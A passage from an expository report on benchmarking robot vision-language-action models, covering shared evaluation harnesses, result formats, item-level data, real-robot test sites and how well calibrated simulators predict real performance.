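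4. `step` carries out the movement in the simulator.
5. `get_step_result` checks whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the cycle repeats from step 2.

A developer adds a benchmark by writing four functions (`reset`, `make_obs`, `step` and `get_step_result`) and adds a model by writing `predict`. If a model predicts several movements at once, the server stores them and passes them on one at a time.

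The user needs two configuration files and two commands, one to start the model server and one to start the benchmark. The harness saves the outcome of every attempt, the settings, and its own version number so that others can repeat the run.

### From N × M to N + M

Because every benchmark and every model uses the same kind of message, N models and M benchmarks need N + M integrations instead of N × M. AI2 lists 18 benchmarks and 13 model servers in version 0.2.0, released in May 2026, so the harness needs 31 integrations instead of 234.

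The right settings for an evaluation depend on both the model and the benchmark, so vla-eval has separate configuration files for pairs such as X-VLA on SimplerEnv's WidowX robot and DB-CogACT on LIBERO. AI2's claim that "the full cross-evaluation matrix fills itself" is therefore close to true of the code, but not of the settings. One wrong setting can ruin a result. X-VLA's success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42% when Choi and colleagues gave it the robot's state from the wrong source.

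The number of checkpoints doesn't shrink either. If every model needs separate fine-tuning for every benchmark, 234 model-benchmark pairs need 234 checkpoints. All-in-one training, which produces one checkpoint per model, would reduce that to 13.

### From 14 hours to 18 minutes

The LIBERO test of 2,000 attempts takes 14 hours mostly because a single simulator is slow. Choi and colleagues measured how many observations per second the simulators could produce and how many the model, CogACT, could process.

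| Part of the test | Observations per second |
|---|---|
| One simulator | 11 |
| 50 simulators in parallel | 365 |
| The model, one observation at a time | 165 |
| The model, in batches of 16 | 468 |

With one simulator, the model could handle about 15 times as many observations as it receives. Splitting the attempts among 50 simulators supplies enough observations, but the model then becomes the bottleneck, because it can process only 165 per second when it takes them one at a time. Grouping observations from different simulators into batches of 16 raises its capacity to 468 per second.

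The researchers keep the simulators' output below 80% of the model's capacity so that a burst of observations doesn't build up into a queue. With 50 simulators, output is 78% of capacity. Total output fell with more than 80 simulators.

At these rates, the whole test would take about 25 minutes, a speedup of about 33 times. The timed run took about 18 minutes, a speedup of 47 times, and Choi and colleagues do not explain the difference. CALVIN took about 33 minutes and three repeats of SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks took about 8.5 minutes, so all three benchmarks take about an hour instead of a day. Running them this fast requires an H100, a high-end GPU, for the model and a second machine that can run dozens of simulators.

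### Reproducing published scores

A harness is useful only if its scores match those from the developers' own test code. Choi and colleagues checked this for six models on three benchmarks. Each cell of the table gives the published score first and vla-eval's score second.

| Model | LIBERO (%) | CALVIN (0 to 5) | SimplerEnv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 → 76.2 | – | – |
| π0.5 | 96.9 → 97.7 | – | – |
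| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 → 96.7 | – | – |
| GR00T N1.6 | 97.0 → 94.9 | – | 67.7 → 59.7 |
| DB-CogACT | 94.9 → 94.7 | 4.06 → 4.02 | 69.5 → 63.5 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 → 97.4 | 4.43 → 4.30 | 95.8 → 94.8 |

On LIBERO, five of the six differences could be due to chance, assuming the published scores also come from 2,000 attempts. GR00T's 2.1-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 1.2 points. But Choi and colleagues tested GR00T with a community LIBERO checkpoint, whose weights may differ from those behind the published score.

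The SimplerEnv gaps are harder to interpret. X-VLA's 1.0-point gap amounts to one attempt out of 96. DB-CogACT's 6-point gap is also well within the margin of about 13 points for 96 attempts, although Choi and colleagues have elsewhere put this model within three points of its published score. AI2 announced in April 2026 that the harness had reproduced six models to within two points, which roughly fits the LIBERO column but not the SimplerEnv scores of GR00T and DB-CogACT.

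GR00T's 8-point gap may have a technical cause. The model takes the position and orientation of the robot's hand as an input, which only an internal version of SimplerEnv provides, not the official one. GR00T scored 0% until Choi and colleagues wrote a patch to supply the input, and their patch may still differ from the internal version.

The matches are close partly because the researchers compared intermediate values with the developers' code and corrected vla-eval until the two agreed. This makes the harness a good copy of the original tests, but it would also copy any mistakes in them. The researchers had not yet checked the other 11 benchmarks in the paper this way.

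### Checkpoints that nobody has released

Only 11 of the 18 cells in the table have scores, because Choi and colleagues had no public checkpoint to run for the other seven pairs. Ye and colleagues list scores for two of those pairs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on SimplerEnv, so somebody probably trained suitable checkpoints for both.

These are some of the easiest cells to fill, because all six models are well known and the three benchmarks are among the most widely used. The share of pairs with a public checkpoint is probably lower for less popular models and benchmarks.

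A second harness has the same problem. In *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026), a team at Baidu describes software for training robot models and testing them. The LoongForge user guide lists three models and five benchmarks, or 15 pairs:

- For seven pairs, a real checkpoint has passed at least one attempt.
- For five, the software runs only with random weights, which gives no meaningful score. Either the trained weights or some of the benchmark's files are missing.
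- The other three are not yet supported.

Software makes a second score cheap for a model that already has a suitable checkpoint, but a developer without one still has to pay for the training, so software alone doesn't fill the score matrix. Releasing existing checkpoints would fill some cells at almost no cost.

### Harnesses built for other purposes

vla-eval connects finished models to benchmarks, while LoongForge-Embodied connects training to testing as well. In *LoongForge-Embodied*, the model's own prediction function rescales the robot's numbers in both training and testing, so there is no second version of that code to get wrong. Each model also declares the formats it uses for the robot's state and movements, and the software picks the matching conversion for each benchmark.

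LoongForge-Embodied supports seven model implementations and five benchmarks: LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin and ManiSkill. RoboTwin's official test program can't be controlled from outside, so the software plugs the model into that program. For the other four, it runs the simulator itself.

Baidu's team also found a problem with splitting LIBERO attempts among several simulators. Each random scene LIBERO sets up depends on how many scenes the same program has already set up, so the 30th attempt would start from a different scene if another simulator ran it as its first attempt. The team solves this by saving the state of the random-number generator before each attempt, so that any simulator can recreate the right scene.

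On eight GPUs, the team cut the time for a 5,000-attempt RoboTwin test of π0.5 from 41 hours to 1.8. Part of the speedup came from not rendering camera images while the model carries out movements it has already planned, since it doesn't use the images then. Another part came from selecting usable random scenes once and reusing them in later tests. The selection takes about an hour, which is not included in the 1.8 hours. With it included, the first test is about 15 times faster than before, and later tests are about 23 times faster. In six comparisons, the fast and slow versions gave success rates within 0.65 percentage points of each other.

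LoongForge-Embodied and vla-eval both finish 2,000 LIBERO attempts in 16 to 18 minutes. LoongForge-Embodied's reported speedups are smaller, at 4 to 11 times compared with vla-eval's 47, but Baidu measured them against a run that already used eight GPUs and eight simulators at once.

*DeepInsight* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) describes a harness for the software of a single humanoid robot at XPENG Robotics. The harness tests every layer of that software, from the language model that interprets instructions to the program that controls the whole body. When a new version of the robot does worse, engineers can trace the problem across these layers. This helps a company develop its own robot, but it adds no scores for models from different developers.

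*Embodied Arena* (2025) covers a different part of robotics. It runs more than 30 models on 22 benchmarks that test how well they answer questions about scenes, navigate buildings and plan tasks. It ranks the models on each benchmark and on seven capabilities, such as spatial perception. The capability rankings combine results from benchmarks that test the same thing. For example, VSI-Bench and OpenEQA both contribute to the results on recognising objects' properties.

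Combining benchmarks in this way makes gaps in a model's abilities easier to see, if the benchmarks grouped under one capability measure the same thing. Planning here means dividing a task into steps, such as "open the drawer" and "pick up the cup". A model can list the steps perfectly without being able to move a robot arm, so these results can't replace scores on LIBERO or RoboTwin.

Other platforms are still mostly plans. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cloud service for testing many robots on many tasks, but in July 2026 the service ran only one task.

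### A common format for results

Different harnesses can produce incompatible results on the same benchmark. For example, the language model LLaMA 65B's reported MMLU score is 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, June 2026) gives this example and presents a common format for results, along with a public database that uses it.

Each record in the database describes one test run and has up to five parts:

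| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from a test run or a published document |
| Model | The model's name and the service or software that ran it |
| Settings | Details such as the maximum length of an answer and how much randomness the model used |
| Results | The score, its scale, whether higher is better, and any measure of uncertainty |
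| Individual answers (optional) | The model's answer to each question and the score for that answer |

A record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* lists a score of 3.8% for Grok 2, a language model from xAI, on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. An outside organisation, Arcadia Impact, ran the test with version 0.3.87 of the Inspect AI harness. The record also specifies that the scale runs from 0 to 1 and that higher is better, which keeps software from treating the result as an error rate.

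Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three common harnesses, and contributors have added more for leaderboards. A program checks each new record for missing or invalid fields. If two sources report different scores for the same model, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both. When an accepted record turns out to be wrong, maintainers add a correction or retraction instead of overwriting it, so readers can see what changed.

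By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, or about nine results per model. Even if no two results covered the same model and benchmark, only about 0.4% of the possible model-benchmark pairs would have a result.

Many of the records are incomplete. Every record names the model, but averaged across the 31 formats the results came in, only 23% give the randomness setting and 27% give the service or software that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records on purpose because a strict rule would exclude most existing results. As a result, a reader may see that two scores disagree but be unable to find out why.

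Other projects have begun to use the database. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* used it to test a method for predicting missing scores. In February 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts the database, launched *Community Evals*, a feature that shows scores on a model's page and marks those that others can reproduce. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send records there. *Evaluation Cards* presents a tool that looks for gaps in the reporting of 101,843 results.

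So far, these tools mainly help evaluate language models. Batzner and colleagues write that their format works best for tests of a single model on text. A useful record of a robot test would also need to specify the robot body, the camera positions, the control format and the number of movements between observations. Contributors could put these in the format's field for additional details, but if they used different names for the same detail, software couldn't compare the records automatically.

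### Results for each question or attempt

A benchmark's average score doesn't show which questions a model got right. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), researchers from six institutions argue that evaluators should publish the model's response and score for each question, or item. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, a database of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 language models to over 160,000 items.

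One of their examples is a test of simple deduction from the bAbI benchmark. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to answer them correctly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. If the items measured only deduction, the name of the animal shouldn't matter. The scores therefore partly reflect a model's tendency to choose certain animals, which an average score could not reveal.

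Item-level data can also expose faulty test runs. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and found that Pythia, an open language model, had blank answers and a score of zero on one reasoning test in the official results. In the rerun, it gave real answers and scored slightly above zero. Anyone who saw only the official average would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task at all.

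For robots, the equivalent of an item is one attempt from one starting position. Publishing every attempt would make small tests more informative. Suppose two models each make 96 attempts on the WidowX tasks, and model A succeeds 66 times and model B 74 times. B leads by about 8 percentage points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12.5 points, so the totals alone don't show that B is better.

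Now suppose the attempts are published and both models used the same starting positions. The models had the same outcome in 84 pairs of attempts, B alone passed in 10, and A alone passed in 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time. The same 192 attempts now give reasonably good evidence that B is better on these tasks.

vla-eval already saves the outcome of every attempt, and AI2 added an option to record each step and a video. The VLA leaderboard, by contrast, collects scores from papers, which usually give only averages.

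The most common objection to publishing test items is that developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes delaying publication, restricting access or withholding part of the test. It also argues that a public list of items helps developers remove them from their training data. This works only if developers want to do so, so delaying publication and withholding items protect better. Publishing items adds less risk for benchmarks such as LIBERO, whose tasks and demonstrations are already public.

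Publishing items also takes work. For one developer, this is mostly converting and uploading files, since the responses already exist once a test has run. Storing the combined data and checking its quality takes more work than any single upload.

### Errors in a shared tool

If everyone uses the same harness, one mistake can affect everyone's results. Choi and colleagues made such a mistake in an early version of the harness vla-eval, which converted rotations differently from the OpenVLA-OFT model's own code. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell from 97% to 83% on LIBERO's goal tasks and from 95% to 56% on its long tasks. Nothing crashed, and the researchers found the cause only by comparing the two programs' intermediate values.

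AI2 points out that separate test code also has errors, and that fixing one team's copy doesn't fix the others. With a shared harness, one fix reaches everyone who updates. The version number saved with each result also shows which tests need rerunning.

This is a good reason to prefer a shared harness, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed. A mistake that affects only one model's movement format would change the ranking, and every user of the harness would get the same wrong order. A second, independent harness is the best safeguard. vla-eval and LoongForge-Embodied both support X-VLA and GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO, so running the same checkpoints in both would check for such errors with little effort.

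For the VLA leaderboard, AI2 relies partly on readers to report mistakes.

### Measuring more than success

vla-eval measures only the success rate, so a robot that finishes a task smoothly gets the same score as one that knocks over a glass on the way. Choi and colleagues list partial progress, efficiency and safety among the things their harness doesn't yet measure.

Other projects measure some of these. *FRAME* provides software with more than 15 measures of task performance, movement quality, safety and efficiency. Wagh and Rudrasamudram, who wrote it, found large differences between success rates and movement quality. They have not yet used the safety measures on a real robot, because those need contact or proximity sensors. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks models by the share of a task's goals they achieve, which gives credit for partial progress.

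A leaderboard from NVIDIA shows why measures other than success rate can matter. Lakeside succeeded in 51.0% of 3,000 attempts and BiMind v0.5 in 49.2% of 1,200, a difference within the margin of error of about 3 points. But Lakeside moved the robot's hand about 30% faster, and it has five billion parameters to BiMind's eight billion. A buyer who needs a fast robot or has limited computing power might therefore prefer Lakeside.

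Each new measure adds a column to the score matrix, and most of these columns start out empty. If researchers save every step of an attempt, they can fill some of the gaps from old recordings. For example, they could calculate how smoothly a robot arm moved, but not the force of a collision if the simulator never recorded it.

### Keeping the software up to date

Benchmarks and models change constantly, so somebody has to keep updating a harness to work with both. Containers help keep old benchmarks running by keeping their software unchanged, but a new model may still need inputs that the common interface lacks. AI2 provides instructions that let Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write much of the code for a new model or benchmark. This takes minutes rather than hours, according to AI2, but checking the result against published scores takes longer.

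Two of vla-eval's 18 benchmarks, RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K, require users to accept a licence and build the container themselves.

A bigger problem is that organisations keep building their own harnesses. AI2, Baidu and XPENG each maintain one. A developer who wants results from all three has to connect the model three times, and the results still come in different formats. Language model evaluation reached this stage earlier and has at least three widely used harnesses. Batzner and colleagues therefore designed a format that works with all of them instead of building another harness. Robot developers could do the same before their results spread across more formats.

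## Can real-robot tests and calibrated simulators serve as a common standard?

Shared real-robot tests can compare models fairly on the robots they include, but so far they cover few robot bodies and few models. Calibrated simulators, which developers adjust to match a particular real robot, seem able to predict how models rank on simple tasks with that robot. There is little evidence that they can predict much more than that.

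### Why physical results are hard to compare

Each laboratory has its own robot, objects and definition of success. A simulator can return a bowl to exactly the same spot, while in a laboratory a person has to put it back. Laboratory tests also often have only 10 to 20 attempts per task.

That person can change the result. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, report that the same model's success rate on the same task, with the same objects, can go from 0% to 100% between test runs, or the other way. On two tasks, they compared three kinds of tester:

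- People who had collected the training demonstrations tried to place the objects as they had then.
- Newcomers had only read the instructions. Their results were less stable.
- The models' own developers, who wanted a good result, got higher success rates. They noticed where the model tended to succeed and moved the objects there, in a way that looked random.

Newcomers can also place an object in one of these favourable spots by accident. If one laboratory reports 80% and another 60%, the difference may therefore come from where people put the objects.

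Success rates also depend on how a test defines success. RoboChallenge divides opening a drawer into four stages: reaching it, turning the gripper, pulling the drawer open and moving the arm back. The last stage earns a point but isn't required for success. A laboratory that did require it would report a lower success rate for the same movements.

### RoboChallenge: robots at one site

RoboChallenge, a project of Hugging Face and the robotics company Dexmal, lets outside developers control its robots over the internet. The model stays on the developer's computer, receives the camera images and sends back movements. The organisers therefore do not have to get it running on their own machines.

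The first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks with ten attempts each. To make the starting positions repeatable, the organisers overlay the first image from a set-aside demonstration on the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues found this more stable than relying on experienced testers, though they don't control the lighting or small camera shifts.

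The fleet has ten robots of four types, but each task runs on only one type. The two-armed Aloha and the one-armed ARX-5 have 11 tasks each, the UR5 has six and the Franka has two. A model may therefore do better on the UR5 than on the Aloha just because the UR5's tasks are easier.

The organisers also can't check which model is running. A developer could enter a model as a generalist but secretly use a different checkpoint for each task, or have a person control the robot. Yakefu and colleagues rely on developers' honesty and encourage them to release their models.

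### StarVLA-α against π0.5

Ye and colleagues ran StarVLA-α on RoboChallenge's 11 ARX-5 tasks, where it succeeded in 33.6% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for π0.5. With 110 attempts per model, the margin of error on this 21-point difference is about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. StarVLA-α did better on eight tasks, worse on two and the same on one.

The two models were tested with the same robot, tasks and scoring, which is rare for physical results, but their training may have been less equal. College volunteers trained the generalist version of π0.5 that received this score, using about 50 demonstrations per task, while StarVLA-α's own developers trained their model. RoboChallenge offers up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, and under its instructions, developers of generalist entries need only train on several tasks at once.

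RoboChallenge also has results for π0.5 trained separately on each task with all the available demonstrations. Those specialists average 40.9% on the same 11 tasks, 7 points above StarVLA-α, a difference within the margin of error of about 13 points. StarVLA-α's result is therefore good evidence that it beats one particular π0.5 generalist, but it doesn't show that StarVLA-α is the better base model.

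StarVLA-α's lead was also measured on only one of RoboChallenge's four robots. The π0.5 generalist succeeded in 20.5% of attempts on the other 19 tasks, so the lead could be quite different on the other three robots.

### RoboArena: the same scene for two models

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, take the opposite approach and let every evaluator choose the task and the scene. One comparison works like this:

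1. An evaluator asks a central server for two models. The server picks them at random and doesn't reveal which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. Both models attempt the task, one after the other, from starting positions that match as closely as possible.
4. The evaluator gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one did better and explains why.

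The starting positions have to match only within each pair, so tests in a kitchen in one city and an office in another can both count toward the ranking.

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking. It gives each model an ability score, and the chance that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are their scores. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. But this formula ignores the task, and a task that is too hard for both models gives little evidence about which is better.

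Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into types of task. Each type has a difficulty, and each model has an adjustment for how well it suits that type. These correspond to the ease and fit of a benchmark score. For each type, the chance that A wins is the chance that A succeeds multiplied by the chance that B fails. Suppose A has an ability of 1 and B an ability of 0, with no adjustment for either. On a task of difficulty 0, A wins 37% of the time and B 13%. On a task of difficulty 5, A wins less than 2% of the time, because both models nearly always fail. The software estimates all these values from the evaluators' preferences alone.

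Evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons between pairs of models, drawn from a set of seven. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to the ranking from all 4,284 attempts than a conventional test's ranking was. The conventional test used 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per model. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

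This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full ranking comes from the same tasks as the comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. The result still suggests that a few fixed tasks poorly predict performance on the varied tasks people choose.

All seven models ran on the same DROID set-up, a Franka arm with a particular gripper and cameras. They were all trained on the public DROID dataset and needed no fine-tuning for new scenes. This makes it easy to share models between laboratories, but the ranking covers only one robot body. Because evaluators choose the tasks freely, RoboArena is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of a single change, such as moving a camera.

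### ManipArena and newer tests

ManipArena's tasks range from putting a spoon in a bowl to sliding a ring onto a rod. ManipArena places the robot in a plain green booth to standardise the surroundings. This makes repeated tests more alike, but the results can't show how well a model would perform in a cluttered kitchen.

*RoboDojo* (2026), one of two tests from that year that cover several robot bodies, reports results for ten models on 18 real-robot tasks with three bodies. Skilled people also steer the robots through the same tasks, which helps show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a task that is hard with that equipment. Each model is trained once per body, with ten attempts per task.

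*RoboColosseum* (2026) uses robots at several sites and fixes the inputs and outputs for each robot body. One track tests how well models work without task-specific training, and another tests how well they learn from new data through controlled fine-tuning. RoboArena and RoboChallenge each measure one of these abilities.

| Test | How it makes results comparable | Robot bodies | Models or systems |
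|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Two unnamed models attempt the same task in the same scene | 1 | 7 |
| RoboChallenge | Testers match the objects to a stored image | 4 | 5 in the first results |
| RoboDojo | All models follow one procedure for resetting scenes | 3 | 10 |
| RoboColosseum | Each body has fixed inputs and outputs at all sites | 4 | 8 |

The five models in RoboChallenge's first results come from only three base models: π0, π0.5 and CogACT.

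### How developers calibrate a simulator

Tests on real robots are slow and wear out the equipment, so developers have tried to build simulators that predict the results. They calibrate a simulator by matching it to one real set-up in four main respects.

The simulated cameras need the same position, angle and lens as the real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) found that covering the robot's wrist camera cut π0.5's success rate to 2%, while covering the outside camera cut it to 20%. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on two easy tasks, where π0.5 succeeded in 60% of attempts with the wrist camera moved and 85% with the outside camera moved. Changes in lighting had little effect. Matching the wrist camera exactly therefore seems to matter more than making the room realistic.

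**Controller.** The same command has to move the simulated arm and the real arm in the same way. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) says the company recorded a real robot's movements and replayed the commands in the simulator. Software then adjusted how strongly the simulated motors pull towards a target and how strongly they damp the movement, to keep the simulated hand as close as possible to the real one. The engineers checked the result on recordings that had not been used for tuning.

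An object's weight, friction and hinge stiffness affect whether a grasp holds or a drawer opens. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues compared the simulated objects' weights with estimates from a language model, and adjusted doors and drawers by manually steering a simulated arm.

The simulated robot needs the same shape, gripper and joint limits as the real one. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues recorded a real Franka arm picking up and pushing cubes of known weight, then tuned the simulated arm until its movements matched the recording.

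The wording of the instructions also affects how models compare. When Kim, Pumacay and colleagues used phrases common in the DROID data, π0's success rate was within 1 point of π0.5's. With other phrases, the gap was 14 points. A simulator with perfect physics can therefore still give the wrong gap between two models if its instructions are worded differently from those in the real test.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

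MolmoSpaces has the strongest published result of the three. For picking up objects, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with results from 752 RoboArena picking tasks. The correlations were also positive for opening and closing things such as drawers, but they were based on fewer real-robot attempts and were more uncertain.

If each point in that comparison is one model and no two models tie, a rank correlation of 0.98 requires at least eight models. The main manipulation results cover only π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and a family of models trained for single skills, so several of the points may represent closely related models.

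RoboLab has 120 pick-and-place tasks and tests models trained only on real DROID recordings. Four of these models also have RoboArena ratings, and both tests rank π0.5 first, followed by π0-FAST, π0 and a model based on PaliGemma. Two random rankings of four models would match one time in 24. The last two models scored 5.0% and 3.4% in RoboLab, a gap about as large as its margin of error. If they had swapped places, the rank correlation would have been 0.8 instead of 1.

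The linear correlation in RoboLab is only 0.68, partly because it compares a success rate with a rating calculated from wins and losses, and the two need not have a linear relationship. Yang, Dagli and colleagues therefore consider the rank order more informative.

For X2Real, X Square Robot built simulated copies of eight ManipArena tasks and tested a single model, Wall-OSS-0.5, in simulation and on real robots. The correlation between the two settings, 0.74 for success rates and 0.84 for progress scores, shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for this model. Because the test covered only one model, it doesn't show whether the simulator would rank two models correctly.

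The intervals in this table use a standard approximation that treats the models or tasks as a random sample.

| Simulator | What the correlation compares | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces, picking | Models | At least 8, if none tie | 0.96 | 0.79 to 0.99, if there are 8 |
| RoboLab | Models | 4 | 0.68 | −0.81 to 0.99 |
| X2Real, all tasks | Tasks, for one model | 8 | 0.74 | 0.07 to 0.95 |
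| X2Real, simpler tasks | Tasks, for one model | 5 | 0.96 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Song and colleagues put the correlation between simulated and real results at about 0.90 to 0.92 for calibrated simulators and 0.5 to 0.7 for uncalibrated ones. Calibration plausibly improves the correlation, but the two groups are less clearly separated than these ranges imply. RoboLab, which matches its cameras to the real robot, has a correlation of 0.68, and X2Real, which calibrates more thoroughly, has 0.74 for success rates. Different papers may also report different measures. For example, MolmoSpaces' result appears both as a correlation of 0.96 and as its square, 0.92.

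Even a perfect correlation doesn't mean that simulator scores match real success rates. If three models succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real attempts and score 10%, 20% and 30% in a simulator, the correlation is 1. The simulator would be useful for choosing between the models, but a buyer who relied on its scores to find a robot that works at least half the time would wrongly reject the two better models.

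### Why a correlation doesn't carry over

X2Real shows how much a correlation can depend on the type of task. The correlation for success rates was 0.96 on the five simpler tasks. Adding three tasks that require precision lowered it to 0.74, although the model, robot and simulator stayed the same.

X Square Robot's recordings suggest why. With the spoon and bowl, the model succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. In reality it usually picked up the spoon on the first try, while in one simulated attempt it needed ten tries. Because the model could retry, the success rates understate how much the simulator differed from reality. When the model had to put a pair of glasses on a shelf, it succeeded in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. A failed first try could fold the glasses' legs, and the model couldn't continue from there.

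A correlation between simulated and real-robot results can also fail to hold for new models. If older models all rely on the outside camera, a simulator with a badly placed wrist camera may rank them correctly. But it would underrate a new model that relies on the wrist camera, even on the same robot and tasks.

Li and colleagues built SimplerEnv, the best-known calibrated simulator, to predict results on the real WidowX and Google Robot. Atreya and colleagues cite it as a simulator designed to look and behave realistically, but write that even such simulators sometimes fail to reflect real performance.

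Results for three recent models show how much its ranking can differ from that of another physical test. All the scores come from specialists.

| Model | SimplerEnv, WidowX (%) | RoboChallenge, 30 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 69.5 | 11.7 |
| π0.5 | 46.9 | 43.7 |
| π0 | 27.1 | 28.3 |

Of the three models, CogACT ranks first in SimplerEnv and last on RoboChallenge's robots, so a reader who used SimplerEnv to choose a model for those robots would have picked the worst one. This comparison isn't a fair test of SimplerEnv's original purpose, because RoboChallenge has neither a WidowX nor a Google Robot. The SimplerEnv score is also for DB-CogACT, the reimplementation, while volunteers trained the CogACT models for RoboChallenge.

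GR00T N1.6 ranks above π0.5 on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks. RoboLab, which uses a different robot and different tasks, also reverses that order. GR00T N1.6 succeeds in 7.2% of RoboLab attempts and π0.5 in 28.0%.

### What a common standard would add

More testing in simulation fills more cells of the score matrix, but it can't show whether those scores predict performance on real robots. A shared physical test could check this for each robot and type of task. If the same ten models ranked in a similar order in both settings, developers would have a reason to trust the simulator for further tasks of that type.

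RoboDojo already includes both simulated and real-robot tests, but X Square Robot points out that it doesn't analyse how well the two agree. MolmoSpaces and RoboLab could make their comparisons with little extra work because RoboArena had already published real-robot results. Relying on those results also limits both to the DROID set-up, and a simulated humanoid would need its own real-robot results.

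Simulators could then run the large test sets. MolmoSpaces has about 2,000 test cases for each type of task, far more than anyone is likely to repeat on real robots for every new model. Physical tests would measure actual success rates and cover what simulators handle badly. RoboLab, for instance, includes only rigid objects. On RoboChallenge, tasks with soft objects such as cloth averaged a success rate of 8%, compared with 42% for simple picking and placing.

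A standard would also have to specify the checkpoint and how much training it may have for the test. The comparison of StarVLA-α with π0.5 shows that sharing robots and tasks isn't enough, because π0.5's score on the 11 tasks rises from 12.7% to 40.9% when it is trained separately for each task. RoboColosseum's two tracks are a good start. To measure the effect of the robot body, organisers would also need to run the same tasks on several robots, which RoboChallenge's first benchmark doesn't do.
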